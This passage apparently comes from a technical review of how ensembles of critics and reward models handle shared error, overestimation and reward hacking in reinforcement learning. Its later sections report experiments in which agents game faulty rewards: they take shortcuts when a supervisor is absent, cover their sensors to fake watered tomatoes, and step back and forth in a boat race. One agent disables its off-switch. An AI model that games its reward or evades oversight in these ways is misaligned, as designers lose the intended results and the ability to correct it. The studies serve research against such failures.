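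The proof still allows shared error to be detected using evidence from outside the ensemble or an additional assumption about how quality behaves. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the logical assumption that opposite claims cannot both be true. They asked pairs of language models whether claims were true, including opposites such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and counting such cases gives a lower bound on shared error without any labels.

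The bound misses every shared error that is consistent, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. On three datasets, 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the count could certify only 2–11%. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to pick out the false claims. It scored 0.82 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.64–0.66 on new datasets. But training it required correct labels, which are evidence from outside the ensemble.

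Critics have a consistency check of their own, the TD-error, but a critic that has fitted a wrong reward perfectly passes it.

### What a search over K candidates can exploit

The variance of the mean error describes a typical answer, but a search picks an untypical one. Afrin and Shihab consider a system that draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution of some variance v. For any λ > 0, the expected value of exp(λ × the largest mean error) is then at most K exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

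E[largest mean error] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), where it equals √(2v log K). Apart from the offset, the mean score of the chosen answer exceeds its quality by at most this bound on average. The chosen answer's quality falls below that of the best of the K answers by at most twice this bound on average, because the chosen answer's error may be high while the best answer's error is low.

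For normal errors with σ = 1, v is the variance of the mean error from the formula above. The bound on the largest mean error is then:

| Ensemble | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One member | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 2.04 | 2.88 |
| A hundred members, ρ = 0.5 | 1.87 | 2.65 |
| A hundred members, ρ = 0 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Searching 1,024 candidates instead of 32 cancels the benefit of the 99 extra correlated members. When errors are independent and normal and K is large, the formula closely approximates the largest error. It is still only an upper limit on the error of the chosen answer, which may not have the largest error.

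The slow growth with K depends on the sub-Gaussian assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. A loophole can produce long-tailed errors if few answers exploit it but those that do receive a huge score.

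Afrin and Shihab extend their bounds to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian conditional on the search history. They warn that repeated policy training can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that the ensemble members overrate. Reinforcement learning trains policies this way, so the bounds may fail where the policy is optimized hardest against the reward.

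### Measuring against an outside anchor

To measure shared error, an auditor needs an anchor, which is an estimate of quality from outside the ensemble. It might come from people, a program that checks answers, or another model. If the anchor equals q + η, where η is independent noise with variance τ², the auditor computes each member's error as eⱼ − η. Because η is the same for every member, it adds τ² to every variance and covariance. Noise in the anchor therefore looks exactly like an error that the members share, and it doesn't change their disagreement.

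Two anchors with independent noise solve this problem. The auditor computes the errors once against each anchor and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the noise. In a simulation with four members and ρ = 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. A single anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

An anchor that shares the members' error creates the opposite problem. If its error is also c, subtracting its score removes c from every member's measured error, so the audit detects no shared error.

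### Simulations and audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their bounds on simulated normal errors, using 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates. No average exceeded its bound. The largest errors reached up to 79% of their bound, but the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound, so the bound on quality loss is very loose. The simulated errors satisfied the theorem's assumptions by design, so the test checks the algebra and the code but provides no evidence about real reward models.

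The first audit of real models used another reward model's score as the anchor. Four reward models from three families counted as only about 1.5 models. With 32 candidate answers, using four models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answer generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. The audit tested only one group of four models, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference.

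A second audit avoided this problem by testing all 31 non-empty subsets of five reward models. The reward models scored 32 answers from a small language model to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and the known solutions served as the anchor. On the 120 test problems, a perfect selector would have found a correct answer 37% of the time. Choosing by the mean of all five models succeeded 10.0% of the time, choosing by the minimum 10.8%, and using the model that had looked best beforehand 7.5%. These differences are within the statistical uncertainty, so the minimum had no clear advantage over the mean. Compared with the average single model, the mean of five found a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overestimated the quality of its chosen answers less.

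The researchers also tried to use real data to certify a limit on the error, with a version of the bound that assumes that scores fall within a known range, rather than that errors are sub-Gaussian. With 80 problems, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. In all 855 cases, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They calculate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

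Finding good anchors was also hard. Answer rankings from two reward models of different families, both outside the ensemble, had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The result of an audit on open-ended prompts could therefore depend on which anchor was used, and there is no answer key to check it against.

### From judges to critics

Afrin and Shihab's proofs and experiments concern judges and reward models, so applying them to critics is an inference. The identification proof carries over easily because it requires only that each member's output be some target quantity plus an error. The search bound carries over less well because it assumes a choice among K fixed candidates, whereas an actor follows the critics' gradient through a continuous range of actions while the critics keep changing.

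An auditor can measure estimation errors that all the critics share if quality means the return under the training reward, because an online agent can then produce anchors by acting. The return in one episode equals the expected return plus noise, and two separate episodes from the same state and action give two anchors with independent noise. If quality means the true return, these episodes don't help, because the rewards they record already contain the reward error.

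A shared error can thus be an estimation error or a reward error, and it can also be statistical or systematic. Unlike systematic error, statistical error shrinks with more data labelled in the same way.

| | Member-specific error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Each critic trains on its own resample of the data and misjudges a rare action in its own way. | All critics train on one replay buffer, in which a rare action happened to pay well. |
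| Systematic error | One reward model's labellers favour long answers, and the other models' labellers do not. | Every critic learns from a reward for average velocity, although the designer wants short commutes. |

Ensemble disagreement responds to the errors in the left column, and more data reduces the errors in the top row. Neither helps with errors in the bottom right cell. Reward errors can also fall in other cells, and some estimation errors fall outside the top left.

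Critics can share an estimation error through their architecture as well as through a common replay buffer or bootstrapping target. If a network of a given size can't represent a sudden drop in value at the edge of a cliff, every copy may overestimate the value of the states next to the edge, however much data it is trained on. This can happen even when the reward is correct.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how much shared data contributes to correlated errors in a related setting. They trained pairs of simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from two language models' activations whether a claim was true. When the two probes trained on separate halves of the data instead of the same examples, the correlation between their errors fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other. Shared sampling noise therefore explained only a small part of the correlation. Critics in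 an ensemble might differ, since they also learn from each other's predictions.

Reward errors can be member-specific when an ensemble contains several learned reward models, which differ in their random starting points and perhaps in their labels. Value error is therefore not the same as member-specific error, and an ensemble's success against one doesn't establish its success against the other.

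### When ensembles of reward models converge

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens as an ensemble of reward models grows. It considers a language model trained to maximise reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Overestimating an answer's reward by 0.5 therefore multiplies its weight before rescaling by 2.7 at λ = 0.5 and by 148 at λ = 0.1.

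In one theorem, n reward models come independently from the same distribution, for instance from separate training runs, and the language model trains on their mean. As n grows, the true reward it earns approaches what it would earn by training on r̄, the average reward model in that distribution. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals the true reward, the trained policy converges to the best achievable one. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the reward models share, so in that case the policy converges to the best one for the biased reward.

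The difference between r̄ and the true reward corresponds to Afrin and Shihab's c, and each model's deviation from r̄ corresponds to uⱼ. The favourable result assumes there is no shared error. Training the models separately on the same preference data doesn't justify that assumption, because a fault in the data can affect every run and so remain in r̄.

The rate is also of little use for deciding how many models are enough, because the bound it comes from contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2M/λ)/λ, where M is the largest absolute reward. With M = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is nearly 5 billion. Actual convergence may be much faster, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

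### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

In the example with ten actions, the optimizer's curse was the gap between the 1.54 that the agent expected and the 0 that it got. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves that this gap, or disappointment, is never negative on average if each option's estimate is correct on average. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is at most that option's true value. The winner's error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

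The curse weakens as one option becomes clearly better, though more slowly than the original paper reported. A year later, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in their figures. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

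Correlation between the errors for different options reduces this disappointment, because an error that raises the estimates for all options equally can't affect the choice. By contrast, ρ is the correlation between different members' errors about the same option, and a high ρ makes an ensemble less useful.

Goodhart's law is the broader observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms:

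- In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, and selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal fails. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades.
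- In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. In the standard story, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The optimizer's curse corresponds to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Smith and Winkler propose the same remedy, combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls high estimates down. But the calculation needs the full variance of the error, and disagreement leaves out the shared part. Suppose true values have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a hundred members have Var(c) = Var(u) = 1. The mean error has a variance of 1.01, so a mean score of 3 should shrink to 3/2.01, or about 1.5. Inferring the variance from disagreement alone would give 0.01 and shrink the score only to 2.97. Even the correct calculation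 only makes the expectation realistic here and doesn't change which option wins, because it shrinks all scores by the same factor.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by cause, whereas the table classifies errors by how they are distributed among members and whether more data removes them, so the categories don't correspond one to one. Regressional noise is shared if all the reward models learn from the same few noisy labels. An extremal failure can be member-specific if the models extrapolate differently to unusual answers, and their disagreement then gives some warning. Altered grades cause errors in every critic that learns from them.

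Learned reward models can suffer from causal Goodhart too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and optimising its score produces longer answers that are no better. Reward models trained on the same comparisons all learn from data with this correlation, so they may well all score the longer answer higher.

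## Experiments that measure how far critics overestimate

The proofs don't establish how large critics' errors are in practice or how much pessimism reduces them. Fujimoto and colleagues measured both when they introduced TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), the algorithm built around clipped double Q-learning.

### How TD3 works

TD3 builds on DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which trains one actor and one critic. TD3 trains one actor and two critics, and keeps a slowly updated target copy of each network. At every time step it does the following:

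1. The actor picks an action, and the algorithm adds a little random noise so that the agent explores. The state, action, reward and next state go into a replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws 100 transitions at random from the buffer. For each one, the target actor picks an action in the next state, and the algorithm adds random noise of at most 0.5 in either direction.
3. Both target critics estimate the value of that noisy action. The lower estimate, multiplied by γ and added to the reward, is the training target for both critics.
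4. At every second step, the actor changes in the direction that raises the first critic's estimate, and the target copies move 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

The actor follows only the first critic, so the minimum affects it only through the targets.

The noise in step 2 averages the critic's estimates over nearby actions. This flattens narrow peaks, where the critic happens to overrate a single action, so the actor gains less by moving to them.

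An experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, motivated the delay in step 4. The estimated values stabilized under a fixed policy however fast the target copies changed, but they diverged when the policy was still learning and the copies changed quickly. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that an inaccurate critic worsens the policy and a poor policy makes the critic overestimate more, so the critic should have time to stabilize before each actor update.

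### Estimates compared with returns

One experiment measured overestimation by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes. Each episode started from a state in the replay buffer and followed the current policy. The experiment tracked both averages over a million steps of training on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

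DDPG's value estimates were clearly above the returns, and clipped double Q-learning greatly reduced the gap. An actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated about as much as DDPG, while a version of the original Double Q-learning overestimated less.

An average over states is a rough measure, though. A critic that is 10 too high in half the states and 10 too low in the rest has an average error of zero but can badly mislead the actor. A critic that is 10 too high everywhere has a larger average error but does no harm. The average error therefore needs to be read together with the policies' scores.

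### What each part of TD3 contributes

Fujimoto and colleagues trained each version ten times for a million steps on four simulated robots. These are the average returns over the last ten evaluations:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, standard settings | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG, retuned | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG plus clipped double Q-learning | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
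| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipped double Q-learning | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without added noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

TD3 scored far higher than standard DDPG on all four robots, but not always because of its critics. On HalfCheetah, about four fifths of the gain came from retuning alone, which included a higher learning rate for the actor, different exploration noise, and a critic that takes both the state and the action as input to its first layer.

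Removing clipped double Q-learning lowers the return by 80% on Ant, a four-legged robot, and by about 44% on both Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, removing it raises the return slightly, and adding it to retuned DDPG lowers the score by 23%. The best HalfCheetah score in the comparison, 10,307, came from the Double DQN variant, which had overestimated about as much as DDPG in the direct measurement.

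Less overestimation usually improved the score, sometimes by a lot, but not always. The evidence is also partly indirect, because the comparison of DDPG with clipped double Q-learning covers Hopper and Walker2d, not the two robots with the most extreme results.

### Hundreds of critics on fixed data

Offline agents can't test an overrated action, so they need stronger pessimism. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested how well taking the minimum of the critics' estimates works on its own. They started from SAC (soft actor-critic), which resembles TD3 but also rewards the policy for acting randomly, and increased the number of critics from 2 to N to create SAC-N.

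Their tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Averaged over 18 datasets from three simulated robots, the scores were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC with two critics | 16.2 |
| Imitating the recorded actions | 49.9 |
| CQL | 73.7 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 |
| EDAC | 85.2 |

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), previously the best-performing method, lowers the value estimates for actions outside the dataset regardless of how uncertain the critic is about each one.

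Taking the minimum of two critics had helped greatly on Ant online, but it was nearly useless on many of these datasets. On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, SAC scored 0.8 with two critics, and SAC-N scored 100.3 with 500. An and colleagues explain the size of the ensemble with an approximation that assumes the critics' estimates are normally distributed. The expected minimum is then the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, about 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 3.04 for 500. Going from ten critics to 500 only doubles the amount subtracted.

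With ten critics on a HalfCheetah dataset, the deduction (the gap between the mean and the minimum of the critics' estimates) was much larger for random actions than for actions from the policy that had collected the data. This supports the idea that critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't test whether the size of the deduction matches the size of the error.

Extra critics added little when the data were broad. On the complete replay buffer of an expert HalfCheetah agent, SAC with two critics scored 86.8, and SAC-N, which uses more critics, scored 84.5.

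### Critics that slope the same way

Hopper needed so many critics because their estimates were too similar, both at the recorded actions and in how they changed as the action moved away from them. Suppose two critics give the correct value for a recorded action, and their estimates rise by 2.0 and 2.1 per unit of distance from it. Half a unit away, they differ by only 0.05. If the correct value actually falls by 1 per unit, both are about 1.5 too high there, and taking the minimum removes almost none of the error.

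EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic), the second method of An and colleagues, adds a penalty during training when the critics' gradients point in similar directions. It needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper datasets, while SAC-N needed 200 to 500. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the large ensemble as SAC-N's weakness and EDAC as the solution.

The penalty also makes disagreement between critics a less reliable measure of their error. EDAC's critics disagree about nearby unrecorded actions partly because the training objective pushes them apart, whether or not their common slope was wrong. The added disagreement still makes the agent more cautious in the right region.

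Diversity mattered most on a dataset of only 5,000 transitions, in which people used a robotic hand to align a pen. EDAC scored 52.1, compared with 25.8 for plain imitation and 9.5 for SAC-N. On several other tasks with the same hand, every method scored close to zero.

### Independent critics in mazes

Ghasemipour and colleagues turned their theorem about independent targets into an algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients). Each critic bootstraps only from its own predictions. The actor then maximises the ensemble's mean minus four or eight standard deviations, which is a larger deduction than taking the minimum of 500 critics. Some versions add a penalty like CQL's.

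The hardest test was a set of mazes in which a simulated ant has to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The reward is 1 near the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 everywhere else. The dataset shows the ant walking along arbitrary paths, so the agent must piece together a route from parts of different episodes. The comparison includes IQL (Implicit Q-Learning), the strongest earlier method on most of these mazes:

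| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, "diverse" | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

In runs with 1, 4, 16 and 64 critics, scores on the large mazes rose with the size of the ensemble. Runs with four critics already scored well, but their scores depended more on the other settings. On D4RL's simpler robot tasks, going from 4 to 64 critics made no noticeable difference. The researchers think this is because those datasets contain a narrow range of behaviour, so learning from them is close to imitation.

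Using independent targets for each critic made a larger difference than changing the number of critics, though the code for independent and shared targets differs by two lines. Agents with shared targets failed the medium and large mazes completely with both 4 and 64 critics, whether the target used the critics' minimum or their mean minus a standard deviation.

The evidence on shared minimums is less consistent for the simpler tasks. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments, a shared minimum over 64 critics did much worse than one over four on 7 of 12 datasets. But An and colleagues got excellent results on the same robots with SAC-N, which also uses a shared minimum. They chose the number of critics for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

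Training with 64 separate networks ran at 11% of the speed of training with one. Ghasemipour and colleagues also tried faster ensembles, such as one network with 64 outputs, which ran at 88% of the speed. These ensembles were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings, probably because members that share weights make more of the same errors.

### Adjusting the amount of pessimism

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly studied how much to deduct from value estimates, and when. Deducting too much causes underestimation and can reduce exploration. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) found in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* that agents with small actor networks often did better with the mean or even the maximum of two critics.

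Hwang and Hong replaced the second critic with a network that learns a low value for each state. It trains on an expectile loss, a squared error that penalises one direction more than the other. At their setting, an estimate that is too high costs 99 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If half the actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, the network learns a value of 0.1, whereas an ordinary squared error would give 5. The training target then mixes this low value with the critic's estimate:

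y = r + γ [(1 − ω) Q(s′, a′) + ω V(s′)]

With ω = 0.2, an estimate of 10 and a low value of 0.1 combine to 8.02. The deduction here depends on how much the actions in a state differ in value, not on whether critics disagree.

Combining this target with TD3's other components gave an average score of 5,940 across five robots, compared with 5,659 for TD3. With SAC, the target raised the average from 5,431 to 5,717. On HalfCheetah, DDPG again did well without any correction, scoring 11,661 compared with TD3's 10,401.

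Hwang and Hong provide weaker evidence about overestimation than the TD3 study does. They plotted average target values on Ant, which were far higher for DDPG than for the other algorithms, but they didn't compare these values with measured returns. DDPG's values were probably inflated, since it also scored worst. But the plot can't show whether the other algorithms' values were accurate or too low.

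Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, kept the minimum and subtracted a further penalty for disagreement:

y = r + γ [min Q − α · std(Q)]

Taking the minimum of two critics already subtracts one standard deviation from their mean, so setting α = 0.2 makes the deduction 20% larger. This value gave the best average improvement across six robots, 18.5% for TD3 and 18.8% for SAC, but individual results varied widely. On Ant, TD3's score rose from about 3,800 to 6,400, while SAC's fell from 6,300 to 4,500.

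The best α also depended on the data. In offline tests on four robots, it was 1 for data from untrained agents, 0.1 for data from partly trained agents and 0.5 for data from near-experts. A user would have to try several values to find the right one.

Soffair and Katz also found that their critics disagreed less during training, and took this as evidence that the penalty reduces overestimation. That doesn't follow, because critics can agree and still all overestimate. Comparing the critics' estimates with returns, as Fujimoto and colleagues did, would have tested the claim directly.

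*Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) instead bases the deduction on random variation in the training targets, and derives bounds on overestimation that assume large errors are rare.

Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) write in *CARE-VI* that disagreement between critics "cannot represent a fluctuation shared by both selector critics". In their method, the two selector critics rank several actions in the next state, and a third critic then estimates the value of the chosen action. The method caps that action's value at the lower of the third critic's estimate and the selector critics' mean. It also assumes a minimum level of uncertainty when deciding which actions to keep, even if the selector critics agree exactly.

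It had the highest average return in all twelve combinations of three algorithms and four robots, although each average came from only three training runs. On Ant, it raised TD3's average return from 4,306 to 6,366. Some margins over the next-best method were tiny, such as 8,512 versus 8,487.

A small test with a known answer shows how the third critic helps. The correct value of an action a is 1 − a², so the best action is 0, with a value of 1. The first two critics both overestimate actions near 0.55, by 0.45 and 0.225 at the peak, so their average there is about 1.04 instead of the correct 0.70. The third critic's error lies near −0.55 instead, so its estimate at 0.55 is correct apart from random noise, and the cap removes the first two critics' error.

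### What the "true value" leaves out

All these studies judge critics and policies by the reward the agent trained on. Fujimoto and colleagues used the original benchmark tasks "with no modifications to the environment or reward" to make their comparison reproducible. Their "true value" is the average return under that reward. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "ground-truth" for the same quantity.

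The correct value for a critic to estimate changes when the algorithm adds something to the reward. Zou and colleagues define the error of TD3's critic relative to the policy's ordinary discounted return, but for SAC they use a return that includes the algorithm's bonus for acting randomly.

In the notation used for the proofs, a critic's estimate is G* + W − D, and the average measured return is G* + W. Subtracting the return from the estimate leaves only the accumulated TD-error, −D. The accumulated reward error, W, cancels whatever its size.

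The final scores don't reveal W either, because they add up the same rewards. Suppose two agents train on a faulty reward, and only an outside observer knows the true one:

| | Agent with one critic | Agent with two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 140 | 128 |
| Measured return under the training reward | 100 | 130 |
| Estimation error | +40 | −2 |
| Return under the true reward | 40 | 25 |

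The second agent is better by every measure in the TD3 study, with more accurate critics and a 30% higher score. But it serves the designer worse, and its reward error has grown from 60 to 105. The true return could equally have risen with the score, and the experiment would have produced the same results.

The third critic in CARE-VI would not help if the reward itself were too high for actions near 0.55. All three critics train on the same target, so they would all learn the inflated value, and the cap would not correct it.

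Tuning has the same limitation, because researchers chose MSG's deductions, Hwang and Hong's ω and the best α by their scores on the given reward. If that reward were faulty, this procedure would select whichever amount of pessimism scored highest on the faulty reward.

None of this weakens the studies as comparisons of algorithms. A benchmark defines its reward as the goal, so the reward error is zero, and the TD3 experiments are good evidence that clipped double Q-learning reduces estimation error and often improves scores. But an experiment can detect reward error only if it scores policies on a second reward that the agent didn't train on. Researchers can do this by corrupting TD3's training reward and keeping the original for scoring (discussed below).

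## Experiments that train exploring agents on a wrong reward

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of environments for testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden performance function expresses what the designers want and so serves as the true reward.

They trained two agents for a million steps each. Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, including the double DQN update against overestimation. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns a policy directly and uses a single critic as a baseline. In four environments, both agents earned high visible reward and did poorly on the hidden measure:

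- *Absent supervisor.* A shortcut to the goal should always cost 30 points, but the visible reward deducts them only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. Both agents took the shortcut when the supervisor was away.
- *Side effects.* The shortest route pushes a box to a place from which the agent can't move it back. The visible reward ignores the box, and so did the agents.
- *Tomato watering.* The visible reward counts tomatoes that look watered. Both agents learned to put a bucket over their heads, which makes every tomato look watered.
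- *Boat race.* Both agents moved back and forth instead of completing laps.

In a fifth environment, A2C learned to disable its off-switch and Rainbow did not. Rainbow learns off-policy, so interruptions don't affect what it learns about the best action. Plain Q-learning has the same property, so Rainbow's correction for overestimation doesn't explain the difference.

### The boat race

The track is a ring of eight cells, four of which have an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point at every step. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

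A lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points, and the 12.5 laps that fit in an episode earn 50. An agent that repeatedly steps onto an arrow and back off earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two moves, so it also earns 50 over the episode. The hidden measure counts net progress around the track, which is 12.5 laps for the agent that circles the track and zero for the agent that steps back and forth.

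The hack and the lap earn the same training reward, so a perfectly accurate critic would assign both policies a value of 50, as would the minimum of two such critics. But an agent that explores at random will find the hack long before the lap, because the hack requires a sequence of two moves and the lap requires eight.

Leike and colleagues write that the poor performance is "not the fault of the agents or the hyperparameters", since nobody designed these algorithms for the problem. They ask how an agent could know that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to earn the reward.

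They also distinguish faulty rewards from what they call robustness problems, in which the visible reward is right but something makes it hard to earn, such as a test environment that differs from the training one. An agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem because it then earns more reward, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. Estimation error behaves like a robustness problem in this respect, because an online agent that acts on an inflated estimate gets less reward than it expected.

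### Planted bonuses for double DQN and TD3

Rainbow's double DQN update is a mild correction. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, also tested TD3, which takes the minimum of two critics. They used seven tasks with a known fault in the training reward:

| Task | Learner | Fault in the training reward |
|---|---|---|
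| Box Moving | Double DQN | A cell pays 5 points, but collecting them repeatedly moves the box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | Double DQN | The penalty for the shortcut is missing in half the episodes |
| Tomato Watering | Double DQN | A bucket makes all tomatoes look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Double DQN | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher, a robotic arm | TD3 | Holding the tip in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 points |
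| Ant | TD3 | Hitting the ground hard while running fast pays ten times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | Running fast with the front end close to the ground pays a bonus |

Each method ran with ten random seeds. The most important comparison is with an Oracle, which is the same learner with the same settings and starting networks, but trained on the true reward. Any systematic difference between the two therefore comes from the reward.

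The ordinary learners hacked the reward, while the Oracle did the intended tasks. On Reacher, the arm has to reach a target that moves to a new place in each episode. Eventually the target landed inside the bonus region, the arm collected 50 points by reaching it, and TD3 learned to return there. On Ant, TD3 chased the bonus but had a lower evaluation return than the Oracle, which received no bonus. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that gaits with very high contact forces are too brittle to learn reliably.

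TD3 used clipped double Q-learning throughout, which takes the minimum of two critics' estimates. This method had greatly improved TD3's returns on Ant when the reward was correct. The experiment therefore shows that taking the minimum of two critics is not enough to prevent reward hacking. It can't show whether doing so slowed the hacking, because it didn't include a version of TD3 with one critic.

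### A filter on incoming experience

The researchers' own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, tries to stop the agent from learning the hack in the first place. It adds a reward model, trained to predict the observed reward, and uses it to check new experience:

1. The agent takes an action and observes a reward and a next state. If the reward is close to the model's prediction, the transition goes straight into the replay buffer.
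2. Otherwise, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates (500 to 7,500 in the gridworlds). Only one copy trains on the new transition.
3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states. Each policy's score is the reward that the model predicts for the first n steps plus the critic's estimate of everything after that. The reward model and critic stay fixed during scoring.
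4. If the copy trained on the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If not, the algorithm discards it and resets the environment.

A copy that has learned to seek a bonus scores badly because the reward model has not yet learned about the bonus. With the filter, the agents reached about the same true performance as the Oracle on all seven tasks.

The copies had to be trained for a long time. Comparing the policy before and after a single update instead did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the critic assigns the hack a high value, and by then the reward model has learned to score it highly too. Testing whether critics agree at that point would have the same problem.

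The filter also needs initial data that contain no hacking, to serve as a standard for comparison. For the gridworlds, these data came from versions of each task without the loophole. For the robots, random movement was enough because it almost never triggered the bonuses. In Box Moving, the filtered agent did no better than plain double DQN without such data, while 300 steps of pretraining prevented hacking in every seed. In Tomato Watering, the filter worked only when the researchers also supplied a model of the environment that tracked the real state of the tomatoes.

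Clean data do not help if they already teach the wrong reward. Opryshko and colleagues say the filter would probably fail in CoastRunners, the video game behind the boat race. A reward model trained on that game would learn that boosts are valuable, so the filter would let the agent keep collecting them. The filter works on faults that produce unexpected rewards, as all the planted bonuses do.

### How the filter's error divides

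Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the policy's true return, the filter rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The worse policy's score can be at most ε too high and the better policy's at most ε too low, so if their true returns differ by more than 2ε, the worse policy still scores lower.

They then divide ε into two parts. With exact knowledge of how the environment responds, and enough test runs to average out chance,

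|score − true return| ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

Here ε_R is the reward model's largest error and ε_Q is the critic's largest error, both measured against the true reward. With the gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the expression becomes 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. The weight on the reward model's error is about 73 times the weight on the critic's, though critics' errors are usually larger because a value is a sum of many rewards.

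The critic's part also includes error from the wrong reward. Suppose the rewards used to train the critic are wrong by up to 0.1 per step. A critic that predicts the resulting returns perfectly can still be wrong about the true return by 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2. With ε_R = 0.1, the bound is 1.57 + 0.43 = 2. If the critic also has an estimation error of 5, ε_Q can reach 7 and the bound rises to 3.07. A better critic can bring the bound back down to 2 but no lower. The bound is a worst case, and the real comparison is likely to be more accurate because the same model and critic score both policies, so many of their errors cancel.

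### An impossible return on Ant

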